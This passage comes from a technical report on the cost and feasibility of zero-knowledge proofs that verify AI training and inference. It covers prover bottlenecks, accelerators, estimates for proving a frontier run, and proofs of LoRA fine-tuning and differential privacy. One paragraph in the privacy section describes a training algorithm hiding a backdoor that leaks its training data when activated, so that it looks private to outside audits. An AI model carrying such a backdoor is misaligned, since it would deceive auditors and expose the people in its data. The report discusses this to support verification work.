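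The host computer can run out of memory too. DeepProve, another prover for language models' answers, used 60 gigabytes of host memory for a prompt of 64 tokens and 260 gigabytes for 1,024 tokens. The model had 270 million weights, which take up about half a gigabyte in 16-bit format.

In most existing systems, the prover's memory use grows in proportion to the length of the computation. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Sublinear Space* (Nye, 2025) proves that for some widely used proof systems it can grow roughly with the square root of that length. The prover splits the computation into blocks, commits to one block at a time and adds up the commitments. The prover has to go through the whole computation several times, so for a training step it would have to store the activations and gradients elsewhere or recompute them on each pass.

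### Where the time goes in six provers

Xia and colleagues ran six public provers and sorted their running time into categories such as computing the witness, sumcheck, lookups, committing and opening. The provers' times are not comparable, so the team compared each category's share of the total. VeriDP proves training with differential privacy, which clips gradients and adds noise so that the model reveals little about any one example. The team ran Expander, an open-source GKR prover, on a single block of a language model.

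| Prover | What it proved | Main measured costs |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One layer of a 7-billion-weight model, 1,024 tokens | Opening commitments, 36% |
| zkLLM | The same layer, 2,048 tokens | Computing the witness, 44%; opening, 26% |
| VeriLoRA | LoRA step, 7 billion weights, 64 tokens | Opening, 47% |
| VeriLoRA | The same step, 2,048 tokens | Lookups, at least 27%; opening, 26% |
| DeepProve | Answers from a 270-million-weight model | Lookups and related sumchecks, 45–63%; committing, 18–25% |
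| Expander | One transformer block | Sumcheck, 80–85% |
| ZKTorch | One block of simple layers | Committing, 56% |
| VeriDP | Private training of very small networks | Committing, opening and computing the witness all near zero |

No single operation takes the most time in every prover, and the slowest operation can change with the length of the input even in the same prover. In VeriLoRA, opening the commitments to the weights of a 7-billion-weight model took about 11.5 seconds at every input length from 64 to 2,048 tokens, because the weights don't change with the input length. Opening the commitments to the activations and other intermediate values took 6.2 seconds at 64 tokens and 54.6 seconds at 2,048. The share of the total time spent computing the witness rose from 4% to 16% over the same range.

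The zkLLM figures probably understate how long a complete system would take. The public code that Xia and colleagues timed is interactive and does not tie the values of the weights to the claim it proves, so a proof still passed after they changed only the weights.

They also tried to speed up zkLLM by changing its software, but the total time fell only from 29.1 seconds to 29.0. Keeping the prover running between stages saved 2.3 seconds, and keeping intermediate results on the GPU instead of writing them to disk saved 1.3 seconds. Grouping the points in the multi-scalar multiplications (MSMs) added 1.3 seconds, because many of the MSMs were too small to benefit. A new method of computing the witness added 2.2 seconds on one server, although it had saved 4.8 seconds on another.

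### Why a faster kernel gives a smaller gain

Speeding up one kernel helps only until another takes most of the time. In older provers for Groth16, a popular SNARK, MSMs took about 70% of the time and NTTs most of the rest. Verma and colleagues found that the best GPU software ran the largest MSMs 800 times faster than a CPU, but NTTs of the same size only 24 times faster. If a proof took 100 seconds on the CPU, 70 for the MSMs and 30 for the NTTs, it would take about 1.3 seconds on the GPU. The NTTs would take over 90% of that, so speeding up the MSMs further would save less than a tenth of the time. In the most extreme case Verma and colleagues measured, NTTs took 91% of the time.

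Researchers disagree about what limits the NTT's speed. Verma and colleagues blame the limited number of integer units. Xia and colleagues measured the NTT using only 9–17% of an A100 GPU's integer capacity. Its threads mostly waited for data, because an NTT combines numbers that are far apart in memory. If Xia and colleagues are right, rearranging the data would help more than adding integer units.

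The same thing happens with sumcheck and hash-based commitments. In *Chimera*, Farheen and Tsoutsos (2026) moved the sumchecks of an existing prover from the processor to a GPU. The sumchecks ran eight times faster on a small problem, but the whole proof was only 1.27 to 1.64 times faster on the largest problems they tried, since the prover still has to commit to the data. Xia and colleagues cite a hash-based design for FPGAs, chips whose circuits can be rewired after manufacture, that makes committing up to 264 times faster than on a processor. A complete proof that uses it is only 3.85 times faster.

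### Why training is harder to prove than inference

Inference needs only the forward pass. A training step takes about three times as much matrix multiplication, and the gradients add to the witness. The backward pass also uses the forward pass's activations, so the prover has to store or recompute them.

Training also takes longer to prove because the weights keep changing. A company running a finished model commits to the weights once and uses the same commitment for every proof. For the 7-billion-weight LLaMA 2, zkLLM takes 531 seconds to commit to the weights and 620 seconds to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens. Spread over a thousand proofs, the commitment adds about half a second to each. If the weights changed after every pass, the prover would need a new commitment each time, which would add 86% to the proving time.

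The prover can combine Pedersen commitments without opening them, so it could compute the commitment to the new weights from the commitment to the old weights and a commitment to the update. But the update has one number for every weight and is different at every step, so the prover still has to commit to that many numbers each time.

With LoRA, the large base model never changes, so the prover only has to make new commitments to the small add-on matrices. This is a large part of why researchers have proved LoRA steps for models with billions of weights, while the largest proofs of full training cover models with about 12 million.

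Proving time also depends on the batch size. Committing to the weights takes the same time for one example as for a thousand, so the commitment time per example falls as the batch grows. But the activations, their gradients and the lookups all grow with the batch, and in large training runs they would probably take longer to prove than the changing weights.

Sun, Li and Zhang wrote in 2024 that extending such proofs to the training of large language models "may pose insurmountable challenges". Nobody has yet proved a full training step for a model of that size.

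### What could make proving cheaper

Smaller fields make each multiplication faster. A 31-bit number fits in one piece, so multiplying two of them takes one multiplication instead of 64. But the random numbers still have to come from a larger extension field. An element of a typical extension consists of four 31-bit numbers, so multiplying two elements takes up to 16 small multiplications. In a sumcheck, the prover can use the small field only until the first random number arrives, because it then multiplies every entry in the table by an element of the extension.

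Xia and colleagues ran Expander on the same transformer block with different fields and commitments. With elliptic curves over a 254-bit field, proving took 13.5 to 14.2 seconds and checking took about 6. With a hash-based commitment and a 31-bit field, proving took 9.3 seconds and checking took 2.4, but the proof was about seven times larger, at 6.6 megabytes. Because the team changed both the field and the commitment at once, the test does not separate their effects.

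Using the tensor cores may bring a bigger gain. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TensorZKP*, split field elements into pieces small enough for tensor cores and rewrote sumcheck and encoding as matrix products. They proved a circuit with 33.6 million multiplications in 0.215 seconds, 36 times faster than earlier GPU provers. They did not test it on a neural network, and one forward pass of a 7-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens takes about 10^13 multiplications, or 300,000 times as many as that circuit. Even if the full 36-fold gain applied to the LoRA step at the start of this section, proving the step would still take 140 to 310 times as long as running it.

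Tong and colleagues did something similar on Google's TPUs, representing each long integer by its remainders on division by many small numbers. Multiplying the remainders separately requires no carrying, and most of the remaining work becomes matrix multiplication. Their software ran NTTs up to 10 times faster than an earlier system on a V100, a GPU from 2017, and MSMs up to 1.2 times faster. They measured only these two operations, and a complete proof would speed up by less than 10 times.

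Another approach is to make many proofs at once. In *BatchZK*, Lu, Chen and colleagues assign each group of GPU threads to one stage of the proof and pass a stream of proofs through the stages, which keeps most threads busy. They report 260 times as many proofs per second as earlier GPU systems. They produced 9.52 proofs per second for VGG-16, an image-recognition network, with each proof covering the classification of one small picture. This approach could suit training, where a developer has many similar steps to prove. A developer can also divide a single step among several machines, each proving a few layers, and link the parts with shared commitments. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total machine time, and the machines have to exchange more data.

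Custom chips have the largest reported gains, but most of these gains were measured against ordinary processors. Xia and colleagues reviewed twenty accelerator designs, including BatchZK, TensorZKP and Chimera. Only three had been tried on neural networks, all of which were image-recognition networks. The table lists some of the designs.

| Design | Hardware | Reported gain | Neural network tested |
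|---|---|---|---|
| TensorZKP | GPU tensor cores | Whole proof 36 times faster than earlier GPU provers | None |
| BatchZK | GPU | 260 times as many proofs per second as earlier GPU systems | VGG-16 |
| Chimera | GPU and processor | Whole proof 1.27 to 1.64 times faster than on a processor | None |
| MORPH (Tong and colleagues) | TPU | NTT up to 10 times faster, MSM up to 1.2 times, than on a 2017 GPU | None |
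| LegoZK | Reconfigurable chip, simulated | 11 times faster on average than an older GPU prover | LeNet, AlexNet, VGG-16 |
| zkPHIRE | Custom chip | 1,486 times faster than a processor | None |

Nine of the twenty designs mainly speed up MSMs or NTTs, while provers for large language models depend more on sumcheck and lookups. None of the twenty focuses on lookups, and only one speeds up witness computation, which took up to 44% of the time in zkLLM.

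Choosing which operation to build into a chip is also hard. In *When Proofs Meet Hardware*, Mo, Guo and colleagues (2026) simulated hardware for NTT and for sumcheck with the same memory and bandwidth, and used each to prove that a polynomial is zero at every point of a given set. Sumcheck was faster for high-degree polynomials, while NTT was often faster for medium-sized problems of low degree because it can reuse data already on the chip. Within a few years, designers of proof systems have also moved from 256-bit fields to small ones and from elliptic curves to hashes, so a chip designed for one generation of proofs could be out of date before it is ready. Xia and colleagues therefore see an advantage in programmable chips and in the AI chips that developers already own.

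## What it would cost to prove a frontier training run

The largest network whose full training anyone has proved has about 12 million weights. Frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, have hundreds of billions. The argument that a full proof of a frontier run is impractical has four premises:

1. A frontier run takes 10^25 arithmetic operations or more.
2. Proving a computation costs many times as much as running it.
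3. The prover has to prove every step.
4. No developer will pay that much.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that not every step needs a proof and would prove random samples instead, which a later section covers. The calculations below assume a proof of every step.

### How large a frontier run is

The 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, is a well-documented example. Meta trained it with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations on 16,384 H100s, NVIDIA's leading data-centre GPU at the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite estimates that runs of this kind cost $60 million to $120 million.

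Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, so the run's total number of operations corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens. If the chips ran at 35% of their top speed, the run took about 30 million GPU-hours over about 77 days.

The assumption about size therefore holds. This run used nearly four times the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, and later runs have probably been larger. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that frontier development was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips. The figures above also cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. A full proof would also have to include the reinforcement learning that follows, which makes up a growing share of training.

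### Where the factor of 500,000 comes from

In 2023 Shavit, who proposed the chip inspections described in the first section, judged that zero-knowledge proofs could not efficiently handle "long sequences of gradient updates on billion-parameter models". Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote this judgement, which still holds for full training as of December 2026.

Baker and colleagues put a number on the problem in 2025. They estimated that proofs of AI computations cost about 500,000 times as much as the computations themselves. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this a training overhead, but it is an estimate for inference, which appears in a footnote and rests on a short calculation:

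- zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove inference for a Llama model with 13 billion weights on an A100 GPU.
- The prover already used most of the GPU's memory, so the GPU could not have worked on several proofs at once. Baker and colleagues took its speed to be one token every 803 seconds.
- In a separate benchmark, the same model on the same type of GPU handled 668 tokens per second without a proof.
- 803 × 668 is about 536,000, which they rounded to 500,000.

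Counting one token per proof is a mistake because, according to Xia and colleagues, the 803 seconds cover a pass over a prompt of 2,048 tokens. That is 2.55 tokens per second, and 668 divided by 2.55 is about 260.

In training, a single pass over a text of 2,048 tokens gives a prediction at every position, and the loss uses all of them, so a proof of that pass covers the whole text. Counting one token per proof would make sense for a server that writes its answer one token at a time and proves a new pass for each.

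The corrected factor of 260 is probably too low for training, because it relies on a benchmark of ordinary serving. Such benchmarks usually include some text generation, which is slower than reading text. For this model, a pass over 2,048 tokens takes about 5.3 × 10^13 operations, which an A100 at top speed could do in 0.17 seconds. Relative to that time, zkLLM's overhead factor is about 4,700. The true factor for a realistic pass is between 260 and 4,700, so the published estimate is roughly 100 to 2,000 times too high.

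Even so, Baker and colleagues were right that the cost was prohibitive at the time. An overhead factor in the thousands is also consistent with the fine-tuning measurements in the previous section.

### Proofs of inference since 2024

Provers for language model inference have become much faster since zkLLM. They are the best evidence of how far proving overhead can fall, because far more teams have worked on proving inference than on proving training.

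zkLLM itself is hard to pin down to a single speed. Its developers reported 620 seconds for the 7-billion-weight LLaMA 2 on 2,048 tokens. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives 388 seconds for a test of the public code on a model of that size, with a 183-kilobyte proof that took 2.4 seconds to check.

The next gain came from *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026), which covers the entire generated text with one proof. zkLLM proves one pass over the text, so a provider who used it to prove each new token would have to prove the earlier text again each time. DeepProve's prover runs on ordinary processors and handles up to 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 86 for a Gemma model with 270 million weights. Xia and colleagues list a similar system, zkAgent, which needs about 0.3 seconds per generated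 token for GPT-2.

In August 2026, Attestable announced $20 million in seed funding and said it had made zero-knowledge proofs of inference practical. Xia and colleagues list its speed as 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4, a 31-billion-weight model, on a single H100. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company described these as alpha results with two temporary limits, a maximum of 16,000 tokens and whole-number arithmetic for the matrix products. Outsiders cannot check the speed because Attestable has not published its code.

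Anthropic released FlashProve with its code on 2 November 2026. Its researchers built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the proof company StarkWare, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that only part of the network, about 17 billion weights, works on each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the main results:

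- The prover handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100.
- A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one.
- Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and then serves about 16 million requests.
- The prover uses about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary processing, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. The comparison is with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, on eight H100s.

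An earlier prover, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Anthropic's technical report as described in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve would be 5,700 times faster, taking about nine seconds.

The models in these tests differ in size, so tokens per second is a poor measure of progress. The arithmetic in an ordinary pass is proportional to the number of tokens times the number of weights each token uses. The last column of the table gives that product per second.

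| Prover | Model | Weights used per token | Hardware | Tokens per second | Weights × tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama | 13 billion | One A100 | 2.6 | 33 billion |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 124 million | Processors only | 2.9 | 0.4 billion |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 | 31 billion | One H100 | 53 | 1,600 billion |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | One H100 | 110 | 1,900 billion |

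By this measure, proofs of large models on a single GPU have become about 56 times faster since 2024. Part of the gain comes from the H100, a faster chip than the A100. Attestable and FlashProve reach similar speeds with different models, which makes Attestable's figure more believable.

Sable, a third recent system, built by Solberg, is also in this range. It takes 92 seconds to prove about 4,000 tokens, or roughly 45 per second, not counting a one-time compilation of about 24 minutes on each machine. It does not hide the weights yet.

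### The bill for a $100 million run

The table shows the cost of proving a run that costs $100 million and takes 30 million GPU-hours, assuming that proving multiplies the run's cost by a given factor. The last column shows how many H100s the developer would need to finish the proof in a year.

| Where the factor comes from | Overhead factor | Cost of the proof | H100s for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
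| Inference, estimate by Baker and colleagues | 500,000 | $50 trillion | 1.7 billion |
| Fine-tuning step, measured by Xia and colleagues | 5,000–11,000 | $500 billion to $1.1 trillion | 17–38 million |
| Fine-tuning step, from the timings of Liao and colleagues | 1,000 | $100 billion | 3.4 million |
| Inference, FlashProve | 72–94 | $7.2–9.4 billion | 250,000–320,000 |

The top figure is nearly half of the world's annual economic output. At a factor of 1,000, the proof would need more H100s than NVIDIA shipped in 2023 and 2024 together (about 2 to 2.5 million, according to estimates cited by Baker and colleagues). A large company or a government could afford the bottom figure, although it is still 72 to 94 times the price of the model.

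All the factors in the table come from inference or from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves most weights unchanged. Nobody has measured the factor for pre-training a large language model, because nobody has built a prover for it.

### Does the inference factor apply to pre-training?

An overhead factor is the time to prove a computation divided by the time to run it without a proof. FlashProve's baseline, the time without a proof, carries over to pre-training quite well. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that Anthropic compared FlashProve with prompt processing, where the model reads a text it already has, as it does in training. If FlashProve's 110 tokens per second is 72 to 94 times slower than the ordinary server, that server was reading about 8,000 to 10,000 tokens per second on each GPU. That takes 270 to 350 trillion operations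 per second, compared with about 350 trillion for a GPU in the Llama run above.

The proving time is much less certain. Committing to new weights at every step adds little to it, because a frontier run uses huge batches. With a million steps, each step covers about 16 million tokens. A million commitments of 39 minutes each take 650,000 GPU-hours, about 0.03% of the 2.2 billion GPU-hours for the whole proof at a factor of 72. Even if the weights were in a format eight times as wide, this share would stay below 1%. The optimiser's square roots and divisions also occur only once per weight in each step.

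The backward pass should not change the factor much either, because it triples the matrix multiplication in both the proof and the training step it is compared with. The proof probably takes somewhat more than three times as long as a proof of the forward pass alone, because of the gradients and the extra lookups.

The number format is a bigger problem. Anthropic tested a version of Maverick with 4-bit weights and whole-number arithmetic. Training needs much more precise numbers than a finished model does, which means more range checks and larger commitments. If the proof had to follow the GPU's floating-point arithmetic exactly, the cost would be far higher. In one comparison described earlier, floating point was nearly 1,300 times slower to prove than whole numbers. If that ratio applied here, the cost would return to about $9 trillion.

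Switching from floating-point to whole numbers has visible effects even in inference. Ticong reports that Anthropic checked 192 replies written by a conventional floating-point system, and none matched the whole-number model's first choice at every token. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that proofs of the whole-number model therefore cover a stand-in for the model that the provider actually runs. To avoid the same objection in training, a developer would have to train in whole numbers from the start.

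Longer texts also take more computation to prove. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and developers train on longer passages. Doubling a passage's length doubles the number of attention scores per token. In fine-tuning measurements by Xia and colleagues, the overhead factor doubled between 64 and 2,048 tokens.

The proofs also have to be joined. At 1,024 tokens per proof, 15.6 trillion tokens give about 15 billion proofs. At FlashProve's proof size, they would take up about 290 petabytes, and checking them all would take about 90 million hours on a single processor thread. That would cost far less than repeating the training, but it would still take about 10,000 threads a year. The developer could compress the proofs with recursion or folding, but that would add computation on top of the factor of 72. Anthropic's tests also ran on one machine, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues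 point out that no existing system models a run split across thousands of connected GPUs.

As models get wider, proving takes less work relative to the computation being proved. Doubling the length of a layer's internal vectors quadruples its weights, so an ordinary pass needs about four times as much arithmetic. But the activations only double, and most of the commitments and lookups grow with them. Xia and colleagues list results that fit this pattern. In zkLLMPoT, the prover that measures a finished model's loss, a model with 13 billion weights took two to three times as long as models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion. In the fine-tuning prover by Liao and colleagues, the proof excluding commitments took 249 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and 122 seconds for one with 3 billion.

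A dense model with 405 billion weights could therefore have a lower factor than Maverick, which uses 17 billion weights per token. That probably would not make up for the extra work of using more precise numbers, training on longer texts and joining billions of proofs. The $7 to 9 billion in the table is an optimistic price for a prover that does not exist yet.

### What a developer would pay

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that developers will accept verification only if it adds less than 10% to the cost of training, which is less than $10 million on a $100 million run. FlashProve's overhead is at least 700 times this limit.

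If developers judge a proof by the percentage it adds to the cost of training, multiplying that cost by 72 is as bad for a $10,000 run as for a $100 million one. The size of the run matters only if someone, perhaps a government, is willing to pay for a proof but cannot get enough money or chips.

Governments have cheaper options, though. Re-running the whole training on machines that both sides trust would cost about $100 million, roughly as much as the original training. A proof that costs 70 times as much makes sense only if the developer refuses to put its weights and data on any such machine. A government could also pay for better chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s with versions that have reliable security features would cost about $120 billion. Proving 13 to 17 runs at FlashProve's factor would cost the same, while the new chips could be used to check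 every run on them.

The choices companies and researchers have made so far also suggest that proving a frontier training run is too expensive. Anthropic calls FlashProve a research prototype, and Ticong notes that the company has not announced any plan to use it in its commercial services. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design for checking what AI data centres do. Its main plan is to evaluate the evidence on isolated computers, with zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B" in case they mature. Attestable's investors are betting that customers will pay for proofs of inference, but those customers could choose to prove only the answers that matter, whereas a full proof of training must cover the whole run.

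### Will the overhead keep falling?

The most common reply to the argument that these proofs are too slow is that the proving overhead is falling quickly. The gains since 2024 support this, and more may come soon. According to ENTER.CO's *FlashProve*, Anthropic says its model Claude produced the system's improvements by finding new ways to apply tools from the cryptographic literature. If AI can do that work, progress depends less on the small number of people who specialise in these proofs.

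Even if provers became another 56 times faster, a FlashProve proof would still cost 1.3 to 1.7 times as much as the training. Reducing that to 5% of the training cost would take an improvement of 1,400 to 1,900 times over FlashProve.

It is also unclear whether a full proof can ever take less computation than the training it proves, because the prover has to commit to the activations and gradients and may have to repeat much of the arithmetic in the finite field. Thaler's prover added less than 1% to the computation for a matrix product, but it made no commitments. Faster provers could well make a full proof affordable for a government that badly wants one. Without a new idea, they are unlikely to reduce the overhead to the few percent that a commercial developer might accept.

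### Proving later, on many machines

A developer could train at full speed, publish commitments along the way and make the proofs afterwards. The proving divides easily, because each passage of text can be proved separately and the prover only has to add up the gradients at the end of each step. FlashProve's prover needs just one 80-gigabyte GPU and about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory, because it loads the weights one layer at a time.

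This solves the problem of delay, but the total work stays at 2.2 to 2.8 billion GPU-hours. The proof would take two and a half to three years on 100,000 H100s, or three to four months on a million. A regulator who wants the proof before the model goes on sale would have to wait that long. A proof that comes after the release can expose a violation only after people have been using the model for months.

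The developer also needs the run's intermediate states to prove it. The weights alone take up 810 gigabytes per state, so a million states take up at least 810 petabytes. The developer could save one state in every thousand and recompute the others, but then the recomputation has to match the original training exactly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that making training exactly repeatable on eight H100s slowed the training of a 7-billion-weight model by 1.6 to 8.2%.

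Waiting also helps because chips and provers improve. A developer could publish its commitments today, store the data and the states, and produce the proof in five years if it has become affordable. Baker and colleagues suggest something similar for checks on training data and code, which a verifier could repeat on stored copies once the methods are better. The prospect of a later check might deter some developers from cheating now. The commitments would have to use a hash function suited to proofs, such as Poseidon. The developer would also need to keep the records safe for years, and one with something to hide could deliberately destroy them.

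### Smaller runs

Runs far below the frontier may be affordable to prove. If proving a run costs 72 to 94 times as much as the training, $100 million would cover the proof of a run that costs $1.1 to 1.4 million. At the Llama run's price per operation, such a run would use 4 to 5 × 10^23 operations, slightly more than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020 and about a twentieth of the AI Act's threshold. This estimate assumes a prover for pre-training that works as well as FlashProve does for inference.

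Such provers already exist for much smaller models. The logistic-regression proof by Garg and colleagues took 70 minutes on one processor thread. A bank or hospital that has to show how it trained a simple scoring model could pay for such a proof today, even with a large overhead, because the training itself costs almost nothing.

Exact proofs may be useful at this scale, where other methods are weak. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to runs on thousands of chips, partly because methods based on sampling and approximate measurement may not distinguish small violations from statistical noise. Cryptographic proofs have no such noise, but a second run on a few dozen chips is easier to hide than a large one.

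## Proving only the fine-tuning, or only the result

Researchers have proved fine-tuning steps for language models with up to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times more than in any proof of full training. They did this by proving a smaller claim, which takes less computation but may leave out what the verifier wanted to know.

### Training a small add-on

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the form of fine-tuning in these proofs, freezes the model's weight matrices and puts a small trainable correction beside some of them. In place of a frozen matrix W, the model uses

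W′ = W + B × A

B is a tall, narrow matrix with as many columns as the short, wide matrix A has rows. This number is the rank, typically 8 or 16. With rank 1, for example, the column (1, 2, 0) times the row (0.1, 0, 0.3) gives a 3 × 3 matrix with the rows (0.1, 0, 0.3), (0.2, 0, 0.6) and (0, 0, 0), so six numbers determine all nine entries. The saving grows with the size of the matrix. One 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in the 7-billion-weight LLaMA 2 has 16.8 million weights, while B and A together have 65,536 at rank 8.

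Freezing the base model's weights reduces the prover's work. One commitment to those weights serves every training step, and the optimiser's square roots and divisions apply only to A and B. A frozen matrix needs no gradient for its own weights, only the one that the previous layer uses, so it requires two matrix products instead of three. But the prover still has to run the text forward and backward through the whole model and account for every activation and attention score.

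Liao and colleagues tested their prover, VeriLoRA, on six models with 3 to 13 billion weights, using one A100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. They trained corrections for only one type of matrix in each attention layer, with one example per batch. Proving a step took 122 to 249 seconds, not counting the commitments, which Xia and colleagues put at about 1,000 times as long as the training step itself. Verification took 1.9 to 3.7 seconds.

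A thousand such steps would take 1.4 to 2.9 days to prove, or 3.2 to 9.3 days if the prover had to repeat every commitment at each step. If proving is 1,000 times slower than training, the same steps take two to four minutes without proofs.

VeriLoRA proves that the forward pass, backward pass and update were computed correctly for a given batch. The published protocol doesn't prove that the batch came from a dataset the trainer had fixed in advance, and its proofs for separate steps aren't linked together. To fill these gaps, a developer would have to add the Merkle paths and the links between steps described earlier.

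The verifier also has to check the starting values of A and B, for the same reason it has to check the initial weights of a full run. LoRA normally starts with B at zero, so B × A is zero and training begins exactly at the base model. A verifier could require B to start at zero and A to be generated from a public seed.

### A fuller claim with thinner evidence

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes VFT, a system designed to prove a whole fine-tuning run. Before training, the trainer publishes a hash of the base model, a Merkle root of the dataset, and the hash of a manifest that lists the data sources, licences, preprocessing code and optimiser settings. The trainer can either draw batches from a public seed, which lets anyone work out which examples each step used, or keep the choice secret and prove in zero knowledge that each example belongs to the dataset.

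VFT can also enforce quotas. Each example carries labels for its source and subject, and the proof shows that the number of examples with a given label stayed within a limit. In one of the paper's cases, medical examples may make up at most 5% of each pass through the data, and the auditor learns only the totals. A regulator could set the limit for patient records at zero. But the trainer writes the labels, so a patient record labeled "general" would pass.

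The reported performance is much better than VeriLoRA's. The 17 to 31 seconds per step given earlier are for texts of 2,048 tokens, with 17 seconds at rank 8 and 31 at rank 16. The proof of the whole run is about 4 megabytes. The fine-tuned model's perplexity is 2 to 3% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning.

These figures are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't name the base model or give its size, and Xia and colleagues list the model as "not reported". The paper also doesn't name the GPUs or the proof software. It describes the hardware only in tiers, and the timings come from a server with two to four 80-gigabyte GPUs.

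A rough calculation suggests that VFT's model was small. The default batch is 64 texts, so if each proof covers a full batch of 2,048-token texts, the prover handles about 7,800 tokens per second on four GPUs. Its speed per GPU is then about 18 times FlashProve's, even though FlashProve proves only inference and runs on a newer chip. Model size alone would explain this gap if VFT's model had roughly a billion weights, compared with the 17 billion that FlashProve's test model uses for each token.

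The paper also gives inconsistent figures for loosening the softmax approximation, which cuts proving time by 10.8% according to the text but by about 20% according to the results table. VFT is useful as a design for tying a proof to data and licences, but its timings are weak evidence that anyone can prove the fine-tuning of a large model in seconds per step.

### What a fine-tuning proof can settle

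The customer in the first section already knows the data and the base model, so a linked proof of every fine-tuning step would be enough to show that the service did what it promised.

A proof of only the fine-tuning gives less support to a developer who denies using patient records, because the base model may already have been trained on them. The denial is stronger if the base model is a public model that another company released before the developer obtained the records, because the proof then covers everything the developer added to it.

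### Proving that training protected privacy

Some developers promise that a model reveals little about any one person in its training data. Differential privacy gives this promise a precise meaning. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one example, and let M be the randomised training procedure. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S) + δ

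The smaller ε and δ are, the less anyone can tell from the model whether that example was in the data.

The usual way to achieve this changes the training step, as *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes. The trainer computes a separate gradient for each example, shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, adds the gradients up and adds random noise. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of σ × C, where σ is a setting that the trainer declares. Suppose that C = 1, σ = 1 and the batch has two examples:

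1. The first example's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the trainer scales it down to (0.6, 0.8). The second is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5 and stays as it is.
2. The sum is (0.9, 1.2).
3. The trainer draws noise, say (−0.4, 0.7), which gives (0.5, 1.9).
4. Dividing by the batch size gives (0.25, 0.95), and the optimiser uses this as the gradient.

Removing either example changes the sum by a vector of length at most 1, and noise of about that size makes the change hard to detect.

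*Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) proves that testing a training algorithm from outside cannot establish any differential privacy guarantee, because the algorithm can contain a backdoor that makes it output its training data when someone activates it. An auditor who never activates the backdoor sees an algorithm that looks private. The proof therefore has to cover the training procedure, since privacy depends on it.

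The proof has to show that the trainer shortened the gradients correctly and drew the noise honestly. Sumcheck can prove a gradient's squared length, which is a sum of squares, and a range check can compare it with the limit. The noise is harder because the trainer could set it to zero if allowed to choose it, and the verifier could subtract it if allowed to know it. One solution is for the trainer to commit to a secret random number before the verifier sends one of its own. The sum of the two becomes the seed for the noise, so neither side controls the seed and only the trainer knows it.

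In one respect, this claim requires less proof than correct training does. The privacy guarantee holds even if the gradients are wrong, as long as each one stays within a length limit and depends only on its own example and the current weights. If a trainer could slip information about one patient into every example's gradient, the limit would no longer protect that patient, so the proof must show that each gradient depends on no other example.

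Two systems show what such proofs cost:

- Confidential-DPproof, which lets a model's owner prove the privacy guarantee without revealing the data or the model, as *PAC to the Future* (2026) explains, is the interactive system from an earlier section that kept its auditor online for 100 hours. Liang and colleagues add that it proved a logistic regression on features of CIFAR-10 images.
- VeriDP takes 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example on one processor core, for networks of up to 11.2 million weights, in figures that Xia and colleagues collected. Memory is its main limit. At that speed, 10,000 steps with batches of 64 would take 2.5 to 63 days.

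*PAC to the Future* argues that differential privacy makes models less useful at scale. It instead proposes proofs for PAC Privacy, a standard in which the noise needed is determined by observing a procedure's outputs rather than analysing its inner workings.

A privacy proof does not show where the data came from, and it may even help the developer with the false denial. If that developer trains with strong differential privacy, the model's loss on any single patient record will be close to what it would have been if that record had been left out of training, so a test for memorised records will probably find nothing. The patients would still have some protection, since the model would reveal little about any one of them.

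### Proving that the weights are nearly the best ones

For some simple models, a prover can skip proving the training procedure and show only that the final weights are close to the best possible ones for the committed data. Gefei Tan and colleagues presented proofs of this kind, which they call proofs of "optimum vicinity", at the CCS security conference in 2025. The method applies to convex problems, such as logistic regression, where the loss forms a single valley.

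The one-weight network from the first section shows the idea. Its loss, (3w − 5)², is lowest at w = 5/3 (about 1.667), and its gradient is 18w − 30. After three training steps the weight is 1.8505, where the gradient is 3.31. The gradient changes by 18 for every unit of w, so the weight must be 3.31/18 = 0.184 away from the best value. The verifier can calculate this distance without knowing where training started or how many steps it took.

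With many weights, the same reasoning gives a limit:

distance from the best weights ≤ length of the gradient / μ

Here μ is the smallest curvature of the loss in any direction. Regularisation, the common practice of adding a small penalty for large weights, ensures that μ is above zero. The prover shows in zero knowledge that the gradient over the whole committed dataset is small. This takes one pass through the data, however many passes the training took.

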